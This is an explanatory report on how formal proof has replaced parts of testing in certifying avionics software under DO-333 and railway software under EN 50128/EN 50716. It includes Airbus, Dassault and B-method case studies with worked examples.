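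The second activity is to show that the set of requirements is complete. The limiter has only one requirement, that its output must not exceed the maximum. A function that ignores both inputs and always returns zero satisfies it. The proof obligation is

*for every maximum m from 0 upward, 0 ≤ m,*

which any prover will discharge at once. In flight, a demand for 220 knots with a maximum of 250 would produce a command to fly at zero knots. Tests derived from this requirement alone would also pass, with full structural coverage.

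Under DO-333 the applicant must show that the requirements specify an output for all input conditions, and input conditions for all outputs. For the limiter, with *d* as the demanded speed and *m* as the maximum, this leads to two cases:

- if *d* ≤ *m*, the output is *d*;
- if *d* > *m*, the output is *m*.

The function that always returns zero now fails, since the output must be 220 when *d* = 220 and *m* = 250. The original requirement is now redundant because neither case can produce an output above *m*.

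Engineers can check much of this mechanically. Moy and Ledinot describe how to show that the cases do not overlap and together cover all input conditions, and then check that each case mentions every output. If the engineer had written *d* < *m* in the first case, nothing would specify the output when the two speeds are equal, and a limiter that returned zero at exactly 250 knots could pass every proof. The coverage check would find this gap because *d* = *m* falls into neither case.

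These checks work only with the inputs and outputs that somebody has already identified. If the limiter's outputs include a warning light that no case mentions, the check will show the omission, but it can't do so if nobody has considered that the crew might need a warning. Moy and Ledinot say that formal methods cannot solve the general problem of finding all missing requirements, and a manual review completes the activity. In the draft that Brown and colleagues describe, an applicant who could not demonstrate completeness had to go back to structural coverage analysis.

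The third activity is to detect unintended dataflow, which is any dependence between inputs and outputs that the requirements do not call for. Suppose the limiter returns the right speed but also overwrites a stored altitude that another function reads. Both cases above remain true, because they concern only the returned speed. A dataflow analysis would show that the function changes the altitude, which the design does not provide for. The engineers must then either add a missing requirement or remove the code. SPARK, a version of the Ada programming language designed for proof, lets programmers declare which data each function may read and change, and a tool checks the declarations against the code. Frama-C offers similar support for C.

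The fourth is to detect extraneous code, which is code that engineers cannot trace to a requirement. DO-333 calls for "review or analysis (other than formal)" here. Moy and Ledinot explain that formal analysis is excluded because no tool can determine, for every program, whether a given line can run. A tool that found every line that can never run would raise too many false alarms to be usable. A practical tool will miss some of these lines, so it is unsound for this purpose.

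Proof can hide dead code. If the limiter contained a branch that ran only when the demand was both above and below the maximum, a prover would accept any statement about that branch, because any statement follows from a contradiction. The branch does no harm while it is unreachable, but a later change might make it reachable. The earlier activities should reveal surplus code that can run and affect a result, so the reviewer only has to read the source for code that cannot run.

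Joyce was less comfortable about unintended functionality. Engineers did not commonly use formal methods to look for it, and he and some others could not see a practical way to do so with the tools of 2011. He warned that applicants without a workable substitute for coverage analysis might have to do almost as much testing as if they had proved nothing.

The drafting subgroup also concluded that it was practical to establish coverage for any one software component by proof or by testing, but not by a combination. It left room for a combined method if researchers developed one. If an engineer proves nineteen of a component's requirements but can only test the twentieth, the applicant may have to measure structural coverage for the whole component and lose much of the saving from proof. It would be better to put the function that can only be tested in its own component before the plan goes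 to the authority.

### From source code to executable code

Engineers usually prove properties of source code, because a function's purpose and structure are still visible there. A high-level requirement might be that the program never enters a particular error state. The engineer can express this in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events, or write a small observer program that detects the state, and then use a tool to show that the program never reaches it. A low-level requirement about one function usually becomes a precondition and a postcondition. DO-178C requires evidence for both normal inputs and abnormal ones (robustness), and an applicant may use proof for either.

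The aircraft runs executable object code compiled from the source. An applicant who relies on a source-level proof must therefore meet an additional objective, property preservation, by showing that the properties proved of the source code still hold for the object code.

A compiler fault can make the limiter behave wrongly even when the proof of its source code is correct. Suppose other software uses a demand of −1 to mean that no valid demand exists. In the source code, −1 is below the maximum of 250, so the limiter passes it on and the next function detects it. But if a compiler fault makes the program compare the two speeds as unsigned numbers, which cannot be negative, the 16 bits that represent −1 are read as 65,535. That is above the maximum, so the limiter commands 250 knots and the aircraft accelerates.

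Moy and Ledinot say the usual remedy is to trace the source code to the object code. Programmers avoid language features that make the correspondence hard to follow, choose compiler options that preserve the order of decisions and branches, and use traceability analyses from the compiler's supplier. Engineers then separately verify any object code they cannot trace to the source. Companies could instead qualify the compiler, but few do because of the effort. Verified compilers are another option, but they also have limits.

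Test-based projects often measure structural coverage on the source code and use the result to argue that their tests of the object code are adequate. Property preservation relies on a similar inference from source code to object code, but a proof depends on it more heavily than testing does, because tests run the compiled program.

For some properties, engineers can avoid the problem by analysing the object code directly. A program's maximum running time and stack use depend on the compiled instructions and the processor, not on the source code alone. Formal methods can replace tests for both properties, and Airbus has used such formal analysis tools on its executables.

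Tests of the executable are still mandatory. Brown and colleagues expected that they would always be the primary means of verifying the executable object code, and Joyce states that even the most comprehensive use of formal methods leaves some testing to do. A proof relies on a description of the computer, which may be wrong or incomplete. Two devices may order the bytes of a number differently, an interrupt may arrive at a moment that causes an error, or a sensor may take longer to start than its data sheet specifies. Tests on the target hardware can expose such problems, but only in the situations the testers create.

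Despite the restriction on mixing evidence, an applicant may prove that every function in a component meets its low-level requirements and then test how the assembled software works with the hardware. Airbus divided the work this way because it wrote its high-level requirements in ordinary language and could not prove compliance with them.

### Which objectives a proof can meet

Joyce thought that formal analysis could at least partly satisfy most of the verification objectives. The table sorts the main objectives according to what Brown and colleagues, Joyce, and Moy and Ledinot report. "In full" applies only if engineers have expressed all the items concerned formally and met the conditions on the method.

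| Objective | Can proof meet it? | Other evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Each level of requirements, design and source code complies with the level above | In full | Review or analysis of the formal translation |
| Requirements do not conflict | In full | The same |
| Algorithms are accurate | In full | The same |
| Every item traces to the level above, and back | In full | The same |
| Separated parts of the software cannot interfere | In full | Justification of assumptions about the computer |
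| Running time and stack use stay within limits | In full, on the object code | Justification of assumptions about the processor |
| Requirements and code follow the project's standards | In part | Review of rules that a tool cannot check |
| Software is compatible with the target computer | In part | Checks of anything the formal description omits |
| The set of requirements is complete | In part | Review for missing functions |
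| Object code complies with its requirements | In part | Property preservation and tests on the target |
| Derived requirements are justified | No | Review |
| There is no extraneous code | No | Review or non-formal analysis |
| Software and hardware work together | No | Tests on the target |

To prove traceability, the applicant must show that the low-level requirements satisfy the high-level ones, which establishes that nothing is missing. The applicant must also show that each low-level requirement is necessary to satisfy some high-level requirement, except for derived requirements, which reviewers must justify separately. A limiter that also recorded the crew's speed selections might satisfy every high-level requirement and still fail this second check.

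Proof has its clearest advantage with requirements that contain "always" or "never". Brown and colleagues point out that a finite set of tests cannot in general verify such requirements. The advantage is smallest at the start of development, when people decide what the system should do, and at the end, when the finished program is integrated with physical equipment. Moy and Ledinot say that the errors found in fielded systems tend to be in the requirements rather than the code.

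### NASA's worked example

DO-333 gave applicants and authorities rules that they had little experience applying. In 2012 NASA's Langley Research Center commissioned a study from Boeing and Rockwell Collins because it expected companies to need more guidance before they used formal methods routinely. *DO-333 Certification Case Studies* (Cofer and Miller, 2014) describes the three resulting case studies, which apply theorem proving, model checking and abstract interpretation to the same product.

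The product is a dual-channel Flight Guidance System. Its software compares the aircraft's actual state, such as its speed, altitude and heading, with the state the crew has selected, and calculates the pitch and roll commands that would make the two match. A dual-channel system has two copies, which must agree on which is in command. The system is realistic avionics software and poses several kinds of verification problem.

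Each family of formal methods suits different problems. For a dual-channel system, an engineer might use a model checker to show that the channels are never both in command, abstract interpretation to check the numerical code, and theorem proving to establish properties of the design for an unlimited range of values. A project might need all three, and its engineers would have to state in the certification plan which objectives each one supports.

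Cofer and Miller directed their evidence only at the verification objectives in Section 6 of DO-178C, which include those in the table. NASA's *DO-333 Case Studies* explains that the material shows how formal methods can be used in a realistic project and is not meant to represent a complete certification effort. DO-178C also has objectives for planning, configuration management, quality assurance and liaison with the certification authority, which proofs about the software do not meet.

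For verification, a company that followed the example would still have to review how its engineers had turned written requirements into formal ones, search the code for extraneous parts, and test the executable on its target computer. The case studies are good evidence that each family of methods can produce material in the form DO-333 requires, but weaker evidence about cost or what an authority would accept, because no aircraft's approval depended on them.

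## What has proof replaced in aircraft programmes, and did it pay?

Airbus began using proof on aircraft software more than a decade before NASA published its case studies. It has replaced tests of individual functions with proof in parts of the software for the A380, A400M and A350. Dassault Aviation has used proof on the flight controls of its Falcon business jets, in place of an analysis that engineers used to do by hand. Staff at both companies say that proof saves effort, mainly because a tool can easily repeat it whenever the software changes, but they have published few measured costs.

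### How Airbus proves a function

Under Airbus's older process, designers described each C function in informal pseudo-code. Testers worked out inputs and expected results from it by hand and ran the function on the target hardware. Colleagues then checked whether the testers had understood the pseudo-code. In *Formalise to automate*, Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues put verification at about 70 per cent of development costs in 2018.

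Unit proof, which Airbus has used since 2002, shows that a function meets its low-level requirements for every input the requirements allow. Duprat, Favre-Felix and Souyris explain in *Formal Verification Workbench for Airbus Avionics Software* that on the A380 it affected only the design phase and the checking of individual functions.

In the process Moy and Ledinot describe, an engineer writes a contract for each function during detailed design. The contract consists of a precondition, a postcondition and a list of the inputs each output may depend on. A programmer then writes the function in C, and an engineer gives the code and contract to a proof tool (Caveat for the A380). The tool analyses how data and control flow through the code, and the engineer compares the result with the design. Next, the tool tries to prove that the code fulfils the contract, and the engineer investigates anything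 left unproved. If the function calls another, the proof uses a simplified stand-in for the called function.

An example from Airbus's newer process shows what a contract contains. The function reports whether a hardware device has finished transferring data. It reads a status register in which one bit means "busy" and another means "error". Its contract has four parts:

- the function reads the register exactly once;
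- if the busy bit is set, it returns "busy";
- if only the error bit is set, it returns "transfer error";
- if neither bit is set, it returns "OK".

The last three parts cover every combination of the two bits without overlapping. The first part is needed because the device can change the register at any moment. If the function read the register once for the error bit and again for the busy bit, the transfer could fail between the two reads. The function would then find no error and no activity, and would report success. A test that held the register constant would miss this mistake, but a proof of the contract would fail. The tool completed the proof for Airbus's actual code without help.

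Airbus checks that the contracts leave nothing out by using the tool to confirm that each one covers all possible inputs and having an engineer confirm by hand that every output has a value in every case. An independent reviewer looks for code that can never run, and engineers analyse the object code, including the effects of the compiler options.

Under DO-178B, Airbus had to persuade the authorities to accept unit proof. According to Souyris, Wiels and colleagues in *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products*, Airbus based its argument on showing, through proof and reviews, that the set of properties was complete.

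### What Airbus still tests

Unit proof replaced low-level tests of both normal and abnormal inputs, except tests for run-time errors such as division by zero. Airbus still tests how functions work together, how long they take and how they behave on the hardware.

These tests matter because unit proof cannot detect when one function relies on a wrong assumption about what another is for. If a function returns a speed in knots and its caller treats the number as metres per second, both may still fulfil their own contracts. In 2009 Souyris and colleagues were developing "integration proof", which would cover a function together with all the functions it calls. They had no affordable way to prove that a whole avionics program met its requirements.

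Another reason they gave to keep testing is that running large numbers of software tests on a new flight control computer also reveals defects in the computer. For a new aircraft, Airbus often develops the computer and its software at the same time, almost from scratch. A company that replaces those tests with proofs loses some of that benefit, and a comparison of software verification costs would not show the loss.

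### Where Airbus saved effort

Moy and Ledinot report that unit proof takes less effort than unit testing, even with the additional analysis of object code, and especially during maintenance. When a requirement changes, testers have to work out new inputs and expected results, which colleagues then have to review. With unit proof, an engineer edits the contract and reruns the prover. If a programmer only makes a function faster, the contract can stay the same. Some proofs will still break and need repair, but Airbus has built the prover into its process management tool, which reruns the proofs automatically.

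The article gives no figure for this saving. In a later Airbus paper, *Formalise to automate*, Brahmi and colleagues write that the effect of formal techniques on efficiency had so far been limited. Designs were still informal and the tools did not work well together, so engineers spent a lot of effort preparing inputs for the provers.

Airbus therefore redesigned the process. Engineers now write the architecture and contracts in formal languages, and tools use these to generate most of what the prover needs. If a function is unsuitable for proof, the same contract can support a test instead. A newer prover, the WP component of Frama-C, was replacing Caveat. *From 80% to 99%* (Correnson, 2017) presented a collaboration with Airbus to automate more of its proofs. Airbus was also introducing the verified compiler CompCert to avoid the analysis that normally traces level A source code to object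 code.

The company wanted to cut the cost of design and unit verification by 75 per cent, but had not achieved this by 2018. Brahmi and colleagues were very confident of a 50 per cent gain on two medium-sized projects, but they had no definite productivity measurements. For one component, they calculated that people had written 22 per cent of the design, code and verification data, and tools had generated the rest. That figure measures volume, and the 22 per cent could well contain most of the difficult work.

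There is stronger evidence that ordinary developers can use the process. Brahmi, Carolus and colleagues (2020), in *Industrial use of a safe and efficient formal method based software engineering*, report on two years of use by about 60 developers, each of whom had 12 days' training before starting. They worked on three new products containing 3,315 C functions:

| Result | C functions | Share |
|---|---|---|
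| Verified by unit proof | about 3,265 | 98.5% |
| Verified by unit test instead | about 50 | 1.5% |
| Needed a person to write loop invariants | 336 | 10% |
| Needed a person to help complete a proof | 75 | 2.3% |

A loop invariant is a statement that remains true on every pass through a loop. Provers often need one because they cannot follow a loop through an unknown number of repetitions. Airbus tested some functions instead of proving them, including some that handle linked lists, in which each item of data points to the next. It also tested 230 assembly language routines, which the prover cannot handle.

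The projects kept to their schedules, and Airbus made the process mandatory for new avionics software developed in-house. But some developers wrote the code before the contract. This weakens the evidence, because a contract written to match existing code can repeat the programmer's mistake, and the proof will then succeed despite the mistake.

### Dassault's robustness analysis

Dassault generates the C code for the Falcon's flight controls automatically from a graphical model. The software units it analyses average about 50,000 lines. The model includes a few hundred assertions, which are conditions that must hold for the software to work properly, even when its inputs are abnormal. Most are simple ranges, such as the values a library function can accept.

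Dassault had never tested these assertions. Its integration tests use pilots and real hardware to exercise the flight controls, and the company found that designing tests to violate an internal assertion would be costly and inconclusive. Instead, control engineers argued by hand that no external input could violate the assertions, which took about a person-month per release.

In experiments that began in 2004, Dassault used Frama-C to prove the assertions instead. It proved about 85 per cent of them by abstract interpretation and the rest by deductive proof. The abstract interpretation also checked for run-time errors, including numbers too large or too small for the computer to represent.

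A static analysis expert sets up the analysis with someone who knows the model. The hard part is finding a few extra assertions about library functions that do a lot of arithmetic. For example, one such function might compute *x* ÷ √(*x*² + *y*²), with *x* between −100 and 100 and *y* between 1 and 100. The result always lies between −1 and 1. But an analysis that tracks only ranges puts the square root between 1 and about 141, and therefore the result between −100 and 100. That could trigger false alarms throughout the program. The expert can assert that the result lies between −1 and 1 and prove it separately. The analysis can then use the narrower range wherever the program calls the function.

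Setting this up takes about a person-month. After that, the engineers who normally verify the model, and who are independent of its developers, can re-run and update the analysis themselves. They need the expert again only if a substantial change to the algorithms makes the extra assertions out of date.

Dassault saves nothing on the first release, because the set-up takes as long as the manual analysis. It saves about a person-month on each later one. Over ten releases, the manual method would take ten person-months, while the formal method would take one, plus the small effort of re-running it. If every release changed the algorithms enough to require a new set-up, the saving would disappear. These are estimates rather than results from a controlled comparison, and they compare proof with manual analysis, so they are weak evidence on whether proof takes less effort than testing.

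### Running time, memory and run-time errors

Some of the most useful formal analyses at Airbus address questions that engineers can answer only in part by testing, such as how long a task could take in the worst case. Engineers fix the schedule of the most critical programs in advance, so every task must finish within its allotted time. Tests measure only the runs that someone tries, so a task that is allotted 10 milliseconds and never takes more than 7 in testing might still take 11 with a rare combination of inputs and memory delays.

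aiT analyses the compiled program using a model of the processor and its memory controller, and calculates a time that no run can exceed. StackAnalyzer does the same for each task's stack memory, the size of which engineers also fix in advance. Both tools may overestimate. If aiT gives 10.5 milliseconds for a task that never takes more than 9, engineers must shorten the code or allot the task more time. Airbus has used both tools for certification credit.

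Astrée checks C programs for run-time errors, such as division by zero, overflow and reading beyond the end of an array. Airbus had previously relied on coding rules, tests and reviews to prevent these. Astrée's designers specialised it for control programs generated from graphical models, and Souyris and colleagues report that it has analysed 500,000 lines of such code with almost no false alarms.

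That precision depends on the kind of program. In *Reducing V&V cost of flight critical systems*, Brat reports how IKOS, a similar analyser built by NASA, performed when checking programs for memory access beyond the end of an array. IKOS settled all 122 checks on an open-source drone autopilot. On an experimental F-15 controller that used a neural network, it left 20 of 292 checks unresolved, which Brat attributes to the way the network stored its data. NASA could not try IKOS on commercial flight systems, so these results may not apply to them.

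Astrée also supports unit proof. To make proofs easier to automate, Airbus has the prover assume that arithmetic does not overflow and that pointers refer to valid, separate areas of memory. Astrée checks these assumptions across the whole program. In 2018 engineers still had to check some preconditions in reviews, but by 2020 Airbus was using Astrée to check those too. The proof of a function is much more convincing when another tool has checked how the rest of the program uses that function.

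### Model checking against testing

The US Air Force Research Laboratory sponsored a direct comparison of model checking and testing in a programme called CerTA FCS. Miller's *Lessons From Twenty Years of Industrial Formal Methods* describes the study. Lockheed Martin had developed the flight control software for an unmanned aircraft, and Rockwell Collins supplied the model checking tools. Two teams worked from the same requirements and communicated only through one Lockheed Martin engineer. They examined a model of the logic that manages redundant equipment. The model has 169 basic blocks, and the software repeats it for each of ten control surfaces.

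The model checking team wrote 62 properties and found 12 errors, while the testers found none. Lockheed Martin rated four of the errors severity 3 and two severity 4. Only severities 1 and 2 can affect flight safety. Two more errors led to changes in the requirements. Of the remaining four, one was redundant and three concerned requirements the developers had not yet implemented. Many of the errors involved intermittent or nearly simultaneous failures, which are hard to produce in tests.

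The result favours model checking, but there are good reasons not to generalise from it. Miller, who worked for Rockwell Collins, acknowledges that the testing was not comprehensive. The researchers had also chosen a part of the software that suited their model checker, with no floating-point arithmetic. Published accounts differ on how much time each team spent. Miller writes that the testers spent almost 50% more time than the model checking team, but in an earlier account they spent almost half as much. If the earlier account is right, the testers spent less time, and the study provides little evidence that model checking was cheaper.

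Model checking also takes some work that testing does not. Whalen, Cofer and colleagues (2007), in *Integration of Formal Analysis into a Model-Based Software Development Process*, explain that a model checker tries every situation that nobody has ruled out, including those that testers know to be impossible and so rarely try. Engineers must therefore write down which inputs can occur, and check whether each counterexample comes from an error in the model, the property, the requirement or an assumption.

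In the programme's second phase, the team analysed software that uses floating-point numbers to calculate commands for six control surfaces. Their tools could not handle floating-point numbers, so they converted them to integers. They found five errors, but the conversion lost precision and made the analysis unsound, so it was useful only for debugging.

Rockwell Collins's own projects provide more evidence about faults, though without a testing team for comparison. Engineers checked 563 properties of software that decides what appears on pilots' displays, and found 98 errors in early versions. By the end of the project, the developers were checking the properties themselves after every design change. In another product, the model checker found 17 errors in the logic that selects flight modes. The product's engineers thought traditional methods might have missed 13 of these and would probably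 have missed one more. They judged this after seeing the errors, which is weaker evidence than a trial.

The effort required for proof can also fall quickly after a first project. Rockwell Collins and the research institute SRI International used a theorem prover on the internal code of an avionics microprocessor, and spent 308 hours for each instruction they proved. On a second processor, they spent about 38. Miller credits experience and reusable proof libraries, but the second processor was also simpler and designed for verification. The first figure also includes the time spent specifying 108 instructions, of which the team proved only 11. A company therefore can't reliably estimate the effort of later proof projects from its first, or assume that the effort will fall as much as it did here.

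### Slow uptake

Few companies followed Airbus's example in public. Wiels, Delmas and colleagues wrote in *Formal Verification of Critical Aerospace Software* (2012) that the industry still did most verification by simulation and testing. Moy wrote in *Formal program verification in avionics certification* (2017) that no avionics certification project had yet acknowledged using DO-333. This admission is more credible because Moy had a commercial interest in wider use of DO-333, as manager of SPARK, the proof-oriented version of Ada, at the software company AdaCore.

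Manufacturers have little reason to publicise their methods, so some may use proof without acknowledging it. Some had also used proof without DO-333. Moy notes that Lockheed Martin used SPARK on the control software of the C-130J military transport from 1997, and that BAE Systems later proved critical properties of that software during maintenance.

Moy thought uptake was slow mainly because companies and authorities had not agreed on how to apply DO-333. AdaCore had worked out a detailed process for SPARK and discussed it with the FAA and EASA. The process includes a way to check that the compiler has preserved what engineers proved about the source code. Engineers compile the contracts into the program as checks and run the integration tests. If the compiler has changed the meaning of the code, a contract that was proved true will very probably fail. They then repeat the tests without the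 contracts and confirm that the outputs are the same. This gives good evidence about the compiler, but only for the cases they test.

Another reason, according to Brat, is that companies avoid formal languages for requirements because they find them too mathematical or not expressive enough. Miller emphasises that once a company has trained hundreds of engineers in one set of tools and the authorities have accepted its process, it needs a compelling reason to switch. He therefore advises tool developers to work with the modelling languages that engineers already use.

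Airbus had gone further by January 2020. The authority had accepted the plans for Airbus's new process, in which CompCert helps to meet the requirements of DO-333, but Airbus had not yet completed the first products developed this way, so no certification was finished. Airbus had nearly two decades of experience, its own specification languages and specialists to support its developers. A smaller supplier would have to buy or build much of this before its first proof could save any money, and would recover the cost only if it maintained the software through many releases.

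## How did proof replace unit testing in railway software?

Paris Metro Line 14 opened in October 1998 with safety-critical software that nobody had unit tested. Its supplier, Matra Transport International (later part of Siemens), had proved the software instead, four years before Airbus began to use unit proof. Matra used the B method, in which engineers write a formal specification and refine it into code, proving each step, whereas Airbus proves that a C function fulfils its contract. The railway standards encourage but do not require such methods for the most critical software.

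### Highly recommended, not mandatory

Published accounts disagree about what EN 50128 demands. Ter Beek and colleagues place formal methods "among the mandatory techniques" for software at the highest SILs. The standard's tables show otherwise. An assessor at the certification company CERTIFER, Boulanger, in *Validation and Verification of METEOR safety software*, reproduces several of them from the final draft of the 2011 edition. They grade formal methods as follows:

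| Stage | SIL 1 and SIL 2 | SIL 3 and SIL 4 | Alternatives at SIL 3 and SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software requirements | Recommended | Highly recommended | Modelling, a structured methodology or decision tables |
| Architecture | Recommended | Highly recommended | Approved combinations of other techniques |
| Design and implementation | Recommended | Highly recommended | Modelling |

According to *Systematic Evaluation and Usability Analysis of Formal Tools for Railway System Design* (Ferrari, Mazzanti and colleagues, 2021), EN 50128 "highly recommends" formal methods for both design and verification at the highest safety integrity levels. Verification is the stage at which a proof would replace a test.

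The standard makes a modular approach mandatory at SIL 1 and above, and design and coding standards mandatory at SIL 3 and SIL 4. For design and implementation at those two levels, the approved combination is a modular approach, well-defined components, coding standards, a strongly typed programming language, and either formal methods or modelling. Modelling can include formal models, state-transition diagrams or sequence diagrams. A supplier of SIL 4 software can therefore use sequence diagrams without any formal proof, and does not have to justify that choice because the combination is approved.

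In *Formal Methods for Safety Critical Systems*, Lecomte also gives the railway grade for formal methods as "highly recommended". Lecomte is research director of CLEARSY, the French company that maintains the main B tool, and would have every reason to mention a requirement to use them. Lecomte contrasts this with the Common Criteria, a security standard that makes formal methods mandatory at its top levels.

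The same grading can allow a supplier to drop tests. The 2011 draft highly recommends measures of test coverage at SIL 3 and SIL 4 but does not make them mandatory. If some code is impracticable to test, the draft requires the supplier to show that it is correct by another suitable technique. EN 50716 still highly recommends dynamic tests and coverage from SIL 1 to SIL 4, according to *EN 50716 Railway Applications* by the test tool company Verifysoft. A supplier can argue for proving components instead of testing them, but has to record its reasons and convince the assessor.

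The supplier has less guidance for this case than an aircraft manufacturer, which can follow DO-333. Boulanger reports that railway suppliers still have difficulty with the equivalent questions of whether property coverage should replace code coverage and how to guarantee that the properties cover the whole model. Boulanger also records projects in which simulation of a graphical model, without proof, replaced component and integration tests, so assessors have accepted more than one substitute for unit tests.

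### From EN 50128 to EN 50716

The CENELEC standard EN 50716 merged EN 50128 with EN 50657, the standard for software on board trains. Ansys (2025), which sells modelling tools, lists among the other changes simpler roles and responsibilities and new guidance on model-based languages and iterative development. The standard now illustrates several iterative life cycles alongside the traditional linear ones. Ter Beek and colleagues report that it confirms the earlier recommendations on formal methods and puts more weight on formal and semi-formal modelling.

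An amendment to EN 50716 now under way will clarify the provisions on artificial intelligence without changing the fundamental technical requirements, according to *EN 50716:2023/prA1:2026* (2026), a notice from Estonia's standards body, EVS. The grading of formal methods should therefore stay the same.

CENELEC's EN 50716 has replaced EN 50128 as the current standard. Estonia withdrew its national edition of EN 50128 on 1 December 2023, according to EVS, while Slovakia's edition of EN 50716 kept the old standard in force until the October 2026 deadline. The European Commission has also given EN 50716 a legal role, so a supplier that follows it can presume, within the standard's scope, that it meets certain EU requirements for signalling.

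Withdrawal of the older standard changes little at first for software already in service. According to the Slovenian edition, SIST (2024), EN 50716 is not retrospective and applies in full to an existing system only after major modifications. For minor changes, the supplier has to follow only the maintenance clause. Line 14's developers wrote its software before either standard existed in its present form, and a small correction to such software would not require anyone to redo the evidence for all of it.

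### The B method, step by step

Jean-Raymond Abrial devised the B method to produce software that is correct by construction. An engineer first writes an abstract machine, which consists of data, an invariant and a set of operations. The invariant is a statement about the data that must always hold, and the operations are the only way to change the data.

Suppose the software decides whether a train may enter a section of track. Its data could be a set called *permits*, containing a pair (*t*, *s*) whenever train *t* has permission to enter section *s*. The safety requirement is that two trains never have permission for the same section, so the invariant reads:

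*for all trains t and u and every section s, if (t, s) and (u, s) are both in permits, then t = u.*

The operation *grant*(*t*, *s*) has two branches:

- if no train has permission for *s*, add (*t*, *s*) to *permits* and answer yes;
- otherwise, leave *permits* unchanged and answer no.

The tool generates proof obligations to show that the invariant is true at the start and that every operation preserves it. At the start *permits* is empty, so the invariant holds trivially. The second branch of *grant* changes nothing. For the first branch, the obligation is:

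*if the invariant holds for permits, and no pair in permits contains s, then the invariant holds for permits ∪ {(t, s)}.*

To prove it, take any two pairs in the enlarged set that contain the same section. If both were there before, they contain the same train by the old invariant. If both are the new pair, they both contain *t*. If one is new and the other old, the old pair must contain *s*, which the branch condition rules out.

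If the engineer forgets the condition and always adds the pair, the obligation becomes false, because another train *u* may already have permission for *s*. The set would then contain both (*u*, *s*) and (*t*, *s*). The prover cannot complete the proof, so the engineer discovers the mistake before any code exists.

Computers do not store mathematical sets directly, so the next step is refinement. The engineer replaces *permits* with an array called *holder*, which has one entry for each section. The entry is the number of the train with permission, counting from 1, or 0 if there is none. A linking invariant connects the two versions:

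*for every train t and section s, (t, s) is in permits exactly when holder(s) = t.*

The refined operation tests whether *holder*(*s*) is 0. If so, it stores *t* there and returns yes; if not, it returns no. The new obligation is to show that, when the link holds beforehand, the refined operation returns an answer that the abstract one allows, and the link still holds afterwards. Both are true because, under the link, *holder*(*s*) is 0 exactly when no train has permission for *s*. The two versions therefore take the same branch, and storing *t* in the array matches adding (*t*, *s*) to the set.

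Suppose a mistake made the operation store *t* in *holder*(*s* + 1) instead of *holder*(*s*). A test that checked only the answer would pass, since the operation would still return yes. The refinement proof would fail, because *permits* would contain (*t*, *s*) while *holder*(*s*) was still 0.

A large program may need several refinements. The last must use only B0, a subset of the B language that contains nothing a programming language could not express directly. A translator then turns it into Ada, along these lines:

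    if Holder(S) = 0 then
       Holder(S) := T;
       Granted := True;
    else
       Granted := False;
    end if;

The specification is useful only if it differs enough from the code. Otherwise, an engineer may prove only that the code matches a copy of itself. *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (Lecomte, Deharbe and colleagues, 2020), written by engineers at CLEARSY, describes specifications that state what must be true after an operation and leave the algorithm to the implementation.

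The example protects against two permissions, but a train without radio equipment could be standing in the section with no permission. Real models therefore also record which sections are occupied. In the software for the driverless shuttle at Roissy airport, near Paris, one variable is the set of occupied blocks (sections of track). According to Atelier B's *Using B as a High Level Programming Language in an Industrial Project* (2021), one safety property is that a block must belong to this set if either of two kinds of detection reports a train there. The refined version replaces the set with a table that marks each block "true" or "false". The table is linked to the set in the same way as *holder* is to *permits*.

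### From SACEM to the Canarsie Line

Railway engineers first used formal proof to address doubts about software that had already been specified and tested. SACEM, a system that protects trains on the RER A suburban line in Paris, was the first project in which the operator RATP had to approve safety-critical software. Pelhate (2001), head of RATP's safety software group, recalls in the presentation *B* that the specifications were ambiguous and that there was no certainty that the tests were sufficient. Engineers rewrote the specification in formal notation and tried to prove that the software met it. They found about twenty errors in design or coding, and SACEM entered service in 1989, a year late.

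RATP wanted formal methods for Line 14 from the start. The line's software had a harder job than SACEM's, because it had to keep driverless trains apart from each other and from trains with drivers. Boulanger and Gallardo (2000) describe how it works in *Validation and verification of METEOR safety software*. Sensors detect whether a train is in a length of track, and the software divides that length into shorter "virtual blocks". In every cycle, it works out which virtual blocks a train might occupy, using the sensors, the trains' reported positions and its result from the previous cycle. It then gives each automatic train a target, a point on the line that the train must not pass.

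This kind of program suits the B method because nothing interrupts a cycle once it has begun, so engineers can treat the cycle as one long operation that must preserve the invariant. Pelhate excluded real-time behaviour and the computer's basic software from the method's scope.

The two accounts from people who worked on the line for RATP both put the B model at about 115,000 lines. Pelhate counts 86,000 lines of Ada, while Boulanger and Gallardo give 150,000, probably because their figure includes the data that describe the line as well as the code. Lecomte's later slides give 86,000 lines of B and 110,000 of Ada, but these figures look transposed, since Lecomte and colleagues had earlier given more than 110,000 lines of B and 86,000 of Ada.

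The Roissy shuttle followed in 2007. Its safety-critical software was larger, but a tool wrote most of the refinements. Engineers wrote an abstract model and part of the concrete model by hand. Siemens's refinement tool then applied standard rules, such as the one that turns a set of blocks into a table, until it reached B0. Automatic refinement produced 64 per cent of the lines of B. The generated code was about 10 per cent less efficient than hand-refined code would have been, but Siemens accepted this because the tool greatly reduced development costs. A mistake by the refinement tool would not endanger a train, because the prover checked its output like any other refinement.

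On New York's Canarsie Line, Siemens had to install radio-based train control on an old line that stayed in use, with equipped and unequipped trains on the same tracks. Line 14's software had looked up braking limits in precalculated tables, but Canarsie's had to calculate speed and energy continuously. Siemens wrote all the vital functions in B except low-level input and output, the configuration files and the main loop, according to *B in Large-Scale Projects* (Dollé, 2007). The Canarsie totals in the following table are sums of the figures in Dollé's charts.

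| | Line 14 | Roissy shuttle | Canarsie Line |
|---|---|---|---|
| In service | 1998 | 2007 | 2006 |
| Lines of B | 115,000 | 183,000 | about 273,000 |
| Lines of Ada | 86,000 | 158,000 | – |
| Proof obligations | 27,800 | 43,610 | about 82,500 |
| Proved interactively | 8.1% | 3.3% | – |

The percentages, from ter Beek and colleagues, matter because interactive proofs take people's time. They correspond to about 2,250 obligations for Line 14 and about 1,440 for the larger Roissy model. The number of separate proofs is lower, since one proof can often serve for several similar obligations. At Roissy, people wrote 745 proofs to cover the obligations that the prover could not prove automatically.

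These figures do not show a steady improvement. Lecomte and colleagues describe a typical train protection model with about 100,000 lines of B and 23,000 obligations. About 3,900 of the obligations (17 per cent) needed interactive proof, a far larger number than at Roissy. The share probably depends as much on how a model is written, and on how much of it a tool has refined by standard rules, as on the strength of the prover.

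### The tests that went and the tests that stayed

Accounts of Line 14 agree that proof replaced unit tests but differ on integration tests, which check that components work together. Boulanger and Gallardo write that unit, integration and function tests shrank to function tests alone. Pelhate's diagram of the B life cycle still includes integration tests, but only between software written in B and software that was not. The two versions are compatible if one keeps the kinds of integration apart:

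| Test | What happened to it with B |
|---|---|
| Tests of single components written in B | Proof replaced them |
| Integration of B components with each other | Proof replaced it |
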